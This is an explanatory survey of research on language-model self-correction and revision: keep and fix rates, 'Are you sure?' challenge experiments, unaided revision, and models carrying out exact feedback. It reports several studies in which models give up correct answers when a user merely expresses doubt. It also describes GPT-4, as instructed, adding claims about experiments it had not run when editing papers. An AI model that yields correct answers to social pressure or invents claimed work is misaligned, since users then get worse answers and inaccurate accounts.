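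accuracy after revision = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

The break rate, the share of correct answers that the revision spoils, is 1 − *k*.

If *a* = 0.80, *k* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.15, then out of 100 answers, the revision keeps 76 of the 80 correct ones and fixes 3 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.79. The model spoils only one in twenty correct answers, but that is four answers, one more than it fixes. To raise accuracy, it would have to fix more than four of the 20 wrong answers, so *f* must exceed 0.20.

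Revision improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *f* is greater than *a* × (1 − *k*). As the first answers get better, there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. With the same *k* and *f*, revision raises a weaker model's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers a stronger model's from 0.95 to 0.91.

The result also depends on which answers the model revises. If it revises only the 20 answers that drew complaints from the discerning user, *a* is 0.40 and the same rates raise it to 0.47. That is a gain of one or two correct answers, compared with a loss of one when the model revises all 100. Experiments usually challenge every answer, right or wrong, so they measure what happens when a complaint carries no information. Users who complain mainly about bad answers should get better results.

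Repeating the revision does not remove the problem. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, a follow-up to their work on this identity, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that if *k* and *f* stay constant, accuracy converges on *f* / (1 − *k* + *f*), whatever the starting point. In the worked case the limit is 0.75, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.79, then to 0.782. A model that starts at 0.50 climbs towards the same limit. If revision never spoiled a correct answer, accuracy would approach 100% as long as *f* was above zero. In tests on eight models, the formula matched the results of five rounds of revision fairly closely. However, the models saw only their latest answer in each round, whereas a chatbot normally sees the whole conversation.

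A text is rarely entirely right or wrong, but the same calculation works for its individual claims or for the items on a checklist. In RefineBench, which uses checklists, unaided revision made texts meet some items they had missed and fail others they had met.

### How the two rates trade off

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the identity and measured both rates for 11 models. They call *k* the confidence level and *f* the critique score. They prompted a revision by asking the question again. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

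| Model and test | Accuracy before | Correct answers kept | Fix rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 71.0 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | 61.2 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, yes-or-no questions | 65.5 | 93.9 | 41.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, school mathematics | 93.6 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, exam questions in many subjects | 84.3 | 88.4 | 49.6 | 82.3 |

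GPT-4 Turbo corrected half of its errors on the exam questions, but its accuracy still fell two points because it started with far more correct answers than errors and changed nearly 12% of the correct ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 combinations of model and test and fell in seven, but only three of the gains were larger than three points. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. On mathematics, the Llama 3 models were more likely to change their answers than the Qwen models were.

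The wording of the request moved the two rates in opposite directions. When the prompt encouraged Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its average fix rate rose from 29% to 49%, but the share of correct answers it kept fell from 91% to 68%. A prompt that stressed confidence in correct answers had the reverse effect. Asking the question again raised the model's scores on the three tests from about 71%, 62% and 62% to 78%, 64% and 65%. By the identity, the prompt to look for errors would have lowered them to about 69%, 58% and 58%. "Find what's wrong with this" may therefore be a worse request than "have another look", at least for a model that is usually right.

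The same trade-off can appear in training. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2 7B only on examples where a wrong answer is followed by a correct one. On yes-or-no questions, it learned to reverse almost every answer, fixing 98.9% of its errors but keeping only 1.3% of its correct answers. Its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. When they mixed in examples where a correct answer stays the same, revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. A high fix rate therefore doesn't show that a model revises well. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that some methods with high rates of self-correction had poor final accuracy in mathematics.

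These two rates don't show why a model leaves a wrong answer unchanged. The model may have missed the error, or the question may be too hard for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these two causes.

### Experiments that ask "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports the FlipFlop experiment, which gave ten models seven tasks with fixed answer options and then challenged every answer. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. It fell by about 8 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" but by about 23 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?", roughly the same drop as when the models were told that a teacher had called the answer wrong.

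All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their correct ones, so their changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its correct ones, but its accuracy fell by 6 points because it had started with about 88% correct. For every hundred questions, it changed about nine correct answers and fewer than four wrong ones, so its accuracy would have fallen even if every change to a wrong answer had been a correction.

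Repeated challenges can lower accuracy further. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash with repeated follow-ups to mathematics questions. Accuracy fell by about 5% with the mildest prompt and about 12% with the most hostile one.

Newer models vary widely in how often they correct wrong answers and abandon right ones. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" They published how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which gives the break and fix rates below.

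| Model and challenge | Correct before | Break rate | Fix rate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 169 | 1% | 23% | 174 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | 169 | 8% | 35% | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Are you sure?" | 131 | 7% | 14% | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 131 | 71% | 16% | 49 |
| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 133 | 54% | 9% | 67 |
| GPT-5.2, "You are wrong!" | 133 | 23% | 16% | 114 |
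| Llama 4 Scout, "Are you sure?" | 73 | 8% | 9% | 79 |
| Llama 4 Scout, "You are wrong!" | 73 | 19% | 14% | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well when the user expressed doubt, but its score fell sharply when the user said it was wrong. GPT-5.2 did much worse after doubt than after being told it was wrong. It's unclear why doubt would do more harm than a flat contradiction, and one test of 200 questions is not enough to show that GPT-5.2 generally behaves this way. The models' first scores were almost the same, so nobody could have predicted these patterns from them. Llama 4 Scout improved after both challenges, mainly because it had so many errors to fix and so few correct answers to spoil.

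Training models to reason at length may help them hold on to correct answers. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent under challenge than ordinary chat models, though the differences were small to moderate. Self-doubt and social conformity together accounted for half of the failures.

None of these challenges includes the correct answer, and Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, shows how much that matters for small open models. Tran tested saying "that's wrong" separately from supplying an answer. The objection alone made models abandon correct answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones. For 81 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one repeat of the question, several more repeats corrected two answers and a fresh conversation corrected none. When the user stated the correct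 answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases. The results for the 81 questions also cast some doubt on the assumption of a constant fix rate, because errors that survive the first revision may be much harder to correct than the rest.

Short factual answers are an extreme case, because rereading an answer can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. In Tran's experiment, models corrected 67% to 76% of the questions they kept getting wrong when they were given a retrieved sentence that contained the answer, and at most 16% when the sentence didn't contain it. Sentences without the answer also led models to abandon up to 70% of their correct answers.

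### Revision without outside feedback

In unaided self-correction, no user doubts the answer, but the instruction to review it can have a similar effect. The best-known evidence is from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Earlier studies had reported large gains from asking models to criticise and revise their answers. Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the revision process with and without this help.

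| Percentage correct | First answer | After two unaided revisions | When the loop stops at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the identity, stopping at the correct answer sets *k* to 1, so accuracy can't fall. Accuracy can also rise even if the model has no skill at finding errors. On the multiple-choice common-sense test, a model that keeps choosing new options until somebody stops it at the correct one will eventually score well.

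Without that help, accuracy mostly fell, including for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 probably fell so far on common-sense questions because the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, so an instruction to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. Gentler wording made the drop smaller in some cases. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%. With their default request to report serious problems, it fell to 88.0% after one round.

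Huang and colleagues also questioned one of the gains reported for Self-Refine, on the task of fitting a long list of concepts into a text. The prompt for criticising the draft explained the task more fully than the prompt for writing it. In their tests with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. This is an argument for users to state their requirements at the start instead of asking for improvements later.

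*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this disputed literature and found that researchers had often been answering different questions without saying so. They might ask whether a model can improve its own best answer alone, whether it can do so with outside information, or whether revision beats other uses of the same effort. Supplying the correct answer makes an experiment unrealistic for any of these questions. Starting with a weak first draft, deliberately or accidentally, makes it an unfair test of whether a model can improve its best work.

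Answering the third question requires a strong alternative for comparison, which many studies lacked. One simple alternative is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, this method scored 88.2% with nine responses, while a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% with the same number.

Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the model itself. Producing the feedback was usually the weak step. They found good evidence of self-correction where models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and where developers had trained them on large amounts of correction data. Unaided revision also worked in a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where a model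 could split its answer into parts and check them separately.

### Newer evidence that revision can help

The survey covers models from 2024 and earlier, and several later studies are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CorrectBench, and tested a range of revision methods on reasoning and code. Self-Refine raised average scores across several models by 6.7 points on competition mathematics and 5.3 points on school mathematics. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it raised them from 18.6% to 40.7%.

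The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks. These questions usually come with four options, so if Tie and colleagues used that format, the initial score of 18.6% was below the 25% expected from guessing, which would suggest a poor first prompt. A low initial score also leaves more room for improvement. Even the rates from the worked case, which lower the score of a model that starts at 80%, would raise 18.6% to about 30%. On school mathematics, telling the models to reason step by step, with no revision, raised scores as much as Self-Refine did, although that instruction did not help on most of the other tests.

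Results also depended on the method. Reflexion, a method designed to use outside tools, lowered the school mathematics score by 19 points when the models had no access to those tools. Models with built-in reasoning generally gained little from extra revision. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors. On 500 of the more complex school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 first solved 66% and then fixed 27% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and fixed 29%, and DeepSeek solved 94% and fixed only 17%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while DeepSeek's more often came from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly, according to the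 models' own classification of their errors.

This is plausible but weakly supported. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so its true fix rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. The pattern also doesn't hold across the larger set of models that Yang and colleagues tested. Llama 3 70B was far more accurate than the 8B version on school mathematics and had a slightly higher fix rate.

Li asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether revision would have raised their overall scores. The identity implies that GPT-3.5 could make up to about 14% of its correct answers wrong without lowering its overall score, compared with only about 1% for DeepSeek.

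The best recent evidence that unaided revision helps comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning problems, expert questions and word games. Revision improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The largest gains were on SAT, where the model must set variables to true or false so that a long formula holds. A solution is hard to find, but the model can check it easily by going through the conditions one at a time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of revision depended heavily on the type of task.

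| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy before | Break rate | Fix rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 | 0 | 74 | 93.6 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 38 | 20 | 34.5 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0 | 77 | 12 | 13.5 |

On SAT, the model fixed most of its errors and introduced none. On the expert questions, it changed more than three quarters of its few correct answers, but its score still rose slightly because nearly all its first answers had been wrong. That rise wasn't statistically significant, and the model may only have replaced some guesses with others. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made larger, significant gains on the same questions, but they also changed at least half of their correct answers.

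Stav and colleagues had two other models rate types of reasoning problem by how easily a solver could check an answer. Revision helped more on problems whose answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65) and on those that needed a lot of reasoning (correlation 0.54). The ratings are only the models' opinions, but the pattern agrees with the SAT results and with Kamoi and colleagues' exceptions.

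A request to improve a text can fall at either end of this range. A model can check whether a summary mentions all five of a report's recommendations, but it has no comparable test for whether an opening is strong enough. In Stav and colleagues' experiments, the task closest to judging an opening is Codenames, a game where the player gives a one-word clue to several target words and many clues may be acceptable. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so over-revision isn't inevitable when there is no single right answer. However, the study did not test long-form writing.

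## Carrying out feedback that is clear and complete

Suppose the reader of the library paragraph instead says, "Cut six words, but keep 'library' and 'café'." The model no longer has to find a fault or guess what the reader wants. If the revision is still wrong, the model has failed to carry out the feedback. Experiments with feedback this clear can measure how often that happens.

A few years ago, language models usually failed to carry out feedback even when it was clear and complete. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on sentences with up to ten offensive words, telling them to remove up to three particular ones. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly, so a model also failed if it changed anything else. The largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of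 the time, and a version of it trained to follow instructions succeeded 35.6% of the time. None of the smaller models reached 9%.

The instruction-trained model could also use comments that people had written on its summaries of Reddit posts. Scheurer and colleagues had it write 20 revisions of each summary and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. Of the revisions they kept, 72% incorporated at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% when the model revised without the comment.

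### Exact feedback from a program

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran a much larger test of the same kind on 19 models. A program checks each draft and lists every rule that it still breaks. The same program decides whether the final text passes, so the feedback can't be wrong or incomplete. The model may revise up to eight times and stops as soon as a draft meets every rule. There were 480 cases of each of three kinds of task:

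- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five given words or phrases. The feedback states how many words to add or delete and which phrases are missing.
- Word placement: given words must appear in the text, stand at given positions or end given sentences. Some tasks also fix the number of words or sentences.
- Sentence rules: the text must have a given number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a range of lengths.

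The tasks were based on human-written texts, so each had a solution. For nine of the models, the table gives the percentage of texts that passed.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Word placement, final | Sentence rules, final | Mean of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
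| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three of its 1,440 cases, while the average model failed nearly half. The gap between models was widest for exact length, where final scores ranged from 1.5% to 99.6%.

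Even the best models needed several revisions to reach an exact length. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, was told exactly how many words to add or delete, but only 32% of its exact-length texts passed after one revision. That rose to 63% after two revisions and 96% after four. Its final score depends on a program that recounts the words after every draft, which few users would do by hand.

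Extra rounds of revision helped much less on the other tasks than on exact length. Between the fourth and eighth revisions, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% to 70% on exact length but only from 53.8% to 54.8% on word placement. The strongest models met the sentence rules in more than 95% of their first drafts, so they had little to revise.

Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a higher average than the 70B version and three newer models that the researchers accessed through online services. This may be partly because the researchers turned off reasoning modes where they could on the models they ran themselves. Doing so probably lowered the Qwen3 models' scores, since counting words is easier when a model can write out its steps.

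In a check on 60 cases, putting the program's feedback in a more structured format lowered Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 83% to 65%.

### The same draft and the same request

To check whether some models do badly in this test because they start from worse drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models identical drafts for 240 exact-length cases. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with three open models of roughly similar size: Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B. Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher in every comparison. Starting from GLM-4's own drafts, for example, Llama succeeded in 85% of cases and GLM-4 in 8%. The difference therefore comes mainly from how the models revise.

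The researchers also measured single edits. They gave ten open models the same texts with feedback that varied only in the target length, asking for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. If a model followed every request, a graph of actual change against requested change would show a straight diagonal line.

Gemma 2 9B's typical edits came fairly close to that line for both cuts and additions. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when asked to delete words and added too little when asked to add them. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request between cutting ten words and adding twenty.

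The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, barely responded to a range of requests to delete text. Instruction training largely fixed this in Llama, which changed the length in the right direction in 90% of cases, up from 31%. After training, Qwen3 8B made the length error larger in 14% of cases, down from 47%, but left the word count unchanged in 50%, up from 36%.

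The models seem to have encoded the feedback. A simple classifier, applied to Qwen3 8B's internal activations shortly before it began to write, identified whether the text was too long or too short with 88% accuracy. Yet the model changed the length in the right direction in only 47% of cases. The classifier's accuracy shows that the information was present in the model, but not whether the model used it when writing.

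Good single edits weren't enough for success either. Gemma's edits were typically about the right size, but the model passed only 30% of exact-length cases, probably because missing the target by even one word counts as a failure.

### Returning to earlier drafts

Models often repeated an earlier draft character for character in the runs they failed. This happened in 85% of failed runs for exact length, 79% for word placement and 90% for sentence rules. In roughly 50% to 70% of failed runs, depending on the task, the last three drafts were identical. For example, a model was told that its text was six words too long and returned the same text. Other runs ended with the model cycling through the same two to four drafts.

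The researchers set the open models to choose the most probable next word every time, which probably makes exact repeats more common than in an ordinary chatbot. But this setting doesn't explain the low scores, because allowing some randomness hardly changed the success of Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B on the 60-case check, and Qwen3 14B did slightly worse.

Repeats predict failure later in the run. Jiang, Liu and colleagues looked at exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions and adjusted for how far each draft was from its target. The odds of later success for a run full of repeats were about 5% of the odds for a run with none. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since both may result from whatever makes the task hard for the model.

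Models may repeat a draft because they keep rereading their old ones in the conversation. To test this, the researchers took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one both with the full conversation and with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. Removing the old conversation raised the share of runs where the next attempt was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. However, final success only rose from 11% to 22% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for GLM-4. On other tasks, removing the conversation sometimes made models repeat themselves more.

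Pasting the draft into a new chat may therefore get a stuck model to produce a different text, but usually not a correct one. Allowing more revisions didn't help much either. When the researchers let 144 failed runs continue for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

### What counting words can show about prose

A text can pass these tests and still be a bad revision. The library paragraph has 39 words. If the target were 33 and the required words were "library" and "café", a model could pass by deleting the six words "Other towns should do the same", even though they are the paragraph's recommendation. A model that had to add six words could pass by adding filler.

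Jiang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring certain words guarantees only a minimum of content, and that they did not measure meaning or quality. They did check whether two models' passing texts kept the names and similar details from the draft. When a text had to keep all of these details to pass, Qwen3.7 Plus's exact-length score fell from 43% to 31%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 88% to 85%. So some models reach the target length partly by dropping content that nobody asked them to remove.

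The exact-length scores can also understate how well models would do in ordinary use. Because tokens don't always match words, a model that can shorten a paragraph well may still fail by miscounting. Someone who asks for "about half the length" would hardly notice a two-word difference. The sentence rules are closer to what an editor might ask for, and most of the models did much better on them.

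### Wrong answers that survive correction

Clear feedback was less effective when models had to correct a wrong answer. Unlike cutting six words, this often requires new knowledge, or at least new reasoning. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained which steps were wrong or how to reach the right answer. It had access to the correct answer, and to a full solution where there was one, but a filter masked the final answer in its feedback.

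The model could try again up to ten times. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so scores could not fall.

Targeted feedback helped much more than just saying the answer was wrong. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score from about 47% to 73% on the AIME 2024 contest problems and from about 86% to 96.5% on GPQA's science questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then the scores levelled off.

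The researchers compared these scores with a target, the score a model would reach if it made full use of the good feedback it received. The best models remained 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to seven problems.

Both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model got above 20% when the numbers were in base 16, which uses sixteen digits instead of ten. The feedback on the base 16 problems could include all the intermediate products, leaving the model only the final addition. However, some of it was unreliable because GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the feedback, was itself weak in base 16.

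OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that the Claude models never solved in four of the question sets. Depending on the set and the model, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", the researchers' term for a model failing to use good feedback properly. Faulty feedback accounted for at most 31%. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Despite its name, feedback resistance also seems to cover cases where a model tried to follow the advice and couldn't.

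On multiple-choice questions, however, models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they were told each time that their last choice was wrong and could have worked through the options one by one. Models also repeated drafts in the length experiment, and a remedy aimed at repetition helped in both cases. When the researchers had the model write 25 answers and discarded any it had already tried, scores rose but still fell short of the target. Simply making the output more random did little.

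Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for why wrong answers survived:

- Familiar subjects: models might cling to what they have read about often. The popularity of a question's subject on Wikipedia had no consistent relation to improvement.
- Longer reasoning: Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.
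- Unusually hard questions: if some questions were simply too hard, different models should fail on the same ones. Of all the questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, the share that all three failed was 36% on AIME but only 7% on GPQA and under 1% on five-digit multiplication.
- Confidence: an early version of the paper found no link between improvement and the probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer. For the published version, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, semantic entropy, which is low when a model gives answers with the same meaning each time it is asked. By this measure, confident answers did resist correction.

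Confidence is the best-supported of these explanations. It may also reconcile these results with the "Are you sure?" experiments, in which models gave up correct answers too easily. If a model's confidence in an answer largely determines whether it keeps that answer after criticism, the model will keep wrong answers it was confident about and abandon correct ones it was unsure about. This doesn't explain why the model was confident in the first place, and the researchers say they cannot fully explain the mechanism.

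### A second bottleneck for weaker models

Specific feedback helps weaker models, but they still sometimes fail to carry it out. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B left about a fifth of the planted errors uncorrected even when the feedback included the fix.

How well a model carries out feedback also depends on what the edit requires. Llama 3.1 8B eventually met the sentence rules in 97% of cases, but it failed most of RefineBench's problems even with guided feedback. Following that feedback, such as "the response should explain X", may require the model to know some law or mathematics.

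For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the second obstacle has nearly disappeared on tasks with checkable rules, provided that they keep getting feedback on what is still wrong. If these models respond badly to vague feedback on such tasks, it is probably because they lack information about what to change. The same may be true for "make this stronger", but the length experiment can't show whether it is, because no program can list the remaining faults of a weak argument.

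Someone using a strong model should put most of their effort into saying what is wrong. With a small model, it is also worth checking that the model made the requested change. If the model returns the same draft twice, editing by hand will probably be quicker than repeating the request.

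## Changes to wording and changes to substance

Vague requests can lead a model to change the substance of a text as well as its wording. In the experiment with planted errors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors after being asked only to improve the answer. Fixes such as restoring a missing step or correcting a reversed cause and effect change the content. But each of those texts contained a definite error. The evidence is more mixed for texts such as cover letters and essays, which may contain only weak passages.

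Models sometimes make large but superficial edits, rewriting whole sentences without making the argument any clearer. They also sometimes change a writer's meaning when asked only to fix the grammar.

### General instructions and a rubric

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit 45 pairs of computer science abstracts. Each pair consisted of a paper's published abstract and an AI-written abstract of the same paper.

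One set of instructions told the model to improve the abstract's quality and listed what any abstract should contain, such as a problem, a method and results. This feedback is vague because it doesn't identify any fault in the particular abstract, though it gives the model more of a standard than "make this better" would. The other set added a rubric describing five qualities of good scientific writing. A program then scored every abstract on those five qualities, using about two dozen measures. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale where 0 is a typical abstract and 1 is roughly one standard deviation better. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

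| Quality | What the program looks for | General instructions | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Sentences that make clear who did what | +0.06 | +0.22* |
| Economy | Few filler words, abstract nouns and strings of nouns | +0.05* | +0.11* |
| Structure | Subject, verb and object close together | +0.02 | +0.09* |
| Coherence | Sentences that pick up words and subjects from the ones before | −0.05 | 0.00 |
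| Framing | The problem and the main claim in prominent places | +0.13* | +0.10 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that models improve sentences but struggle with the text as a whole. The rubric results fit that conclusion fairly well, since agency, economy and structure are all properties of single sentences. The results from the general instructions fit it less well, because their largest average gain was in framing, which depends on the whole abstract. The models specifically failed to improve coherence, even when the rubric listed the measures that the program would use.

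The rubric also gave the models an advantage like the one in RefineBench, where guided feedback came from the grader's own checklist. A model told that a program will count passive sentences can remove them. But even the unguided models did better than people by these measures. Researchers had earlier offered people with relevant expertise a reward for edits that reviewers would accept, and those edits didn't significantly change the average score for any of the five qualities.

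Weak abstracts improved the most. With the rubric, abstracts in the lower half for a given quality rose on average from about the 27th percentile to the 47th. Those in the upper half rose slightly in economy, from the 74th percentile to the 79th, but fell from the 74th to the 60th in coherence and from the 76th to the 64th in framing.

Some of this would happen even if the models edited without any skill. If somebody rewrote sentences at random, abstracts with unusually low scores would probably do better afterwards and those with unusually high scores would probably do worse, because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle. For coherence, the low scorers gained 10 percentile points and the high scorers lost 14, so the edits may have reshuffled the scores more than they improved or worsened coherence. For agency, by contrast, the low scorers gained 34 points and the high scorers lost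 fewer than 4, a loss small enough to be chance.

Those gains are real by the program's measures, but such measures can't show whether an abstract explains the research better. The results also can't show whether a model would have supplied a missing argument, because both sets of instructions prohibited adding new information.

### Wide edits

In a second test, Da Silva and colleagues took 200 edits that people had made to the abstracts and asked the models to improve the same parts of the text. The table shows the extent of the changes, as percentages of all edits.

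| Extent of the change | People | Models, general instructions | Models told to match the person's extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A phrase | 53 | 14 | 46 |
| A sentence or more | 37 | 86 | 53 |

The models usually rewrote at least a sentence where people often changed only a phrase. An explicit limit on how much to change brought the models' edits much closer in size to people's, but it also roughly halved the gains on low-scoring text, from about 9 percentile points with the rubric to 4.5. Some of the improvement therefore came from the wider rewriting.

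Someone who asks a model to improve one phrase should also check the sentences around it, which is harder in longer texts.

### How feedback changes the kind of edit

If a vague request leads a model to work on style, specific feedback should draw it towards content. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by having a model sort Gemini 3 Flash's revisions by their main improvement. The categories were three kinds of content edit (correcting a fact, adding something missing, and repairing the logic), three kinds of style edit (tone, conciseness, and formatting or structure), and no improvement. With feedback, content edits increased relative to style edits, and fewer revisions counted as no improvement.

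This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers looked only at cases where Gemini fixed the planted error with feedback and missed it without feedback. The planted errors were errors of content, so revisions that fixed them would almost always count as content edits. The comparison does suggest that when a model misses the error, it more often polishes the wording or makes changes that achieve nothing.

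Changes to content can also fail to address the feedback. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of how models revise under a series of comments, gives an example in which the model answered an off-topic question that it should have declined. Although the feedback pointed this out, the model kept arguing that AI doesn't make painting irrelevant and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. All five attempts failed the same requirement. In another example, the model reworded a refusal in every revision but still gave the user's netball team as the reason.

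Swapping one side job for another changes the text's content, unlike rewording the refusal, but neither edit addressed the complaint. A high share of content edits therefore doesn't prove that revisions are working.

### Repeating the comment back

*ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) found another way that edits can look responsive without adding much. GPT-4 edited computer science papers in response to reviewers' comments. Two experts compared its edits with those made by the papers' authors for 85 comments.

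| Percentage of edits that | GPT-4 | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the wording of the comment | 48 | 4 |
| Do just what the reviewer asked | 94 | 68 |
| Contain technical details, or placeholders for them | 38 | 53 |
| Promise something later or elsewhere | 21 | 6 |

One reviewer wanted the authors to test their method with more natural disturbances, such as noisy or blurred input. GPT-4 added a sentence saying that "we also investigate" performance under such disturbances, and gave the reviewer's own examples. That counts as a content edit, because the paper now makes a new claim. But it contains hardly anything that wasn't already in the comment, and GPT-4 had no such experiment to report. (The researchers had told it to use placeholders or invent technical details where it lacked them.)

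Authors were more willing to dispute a reviewer's comment in their revisions, which GPT-4 almost never did. For example, when a reviewer suggested that a paper used too much of its data for training, the authors replied in the text that their way of dividing the data was standard.

D'Arcy and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 followed the wording of comments but missed their intent. The evidence that it followed the wording is strong, but the evidence that it missed the intent is more indirect, because the experts knew which edits were GPT-4's and did not judge whether any edit was correct. They also considered GPT-4's edits and the human authors' edits about equally thorough overall, with GPT-4's more thorough in 25% of cases and the human authors' in 29%.

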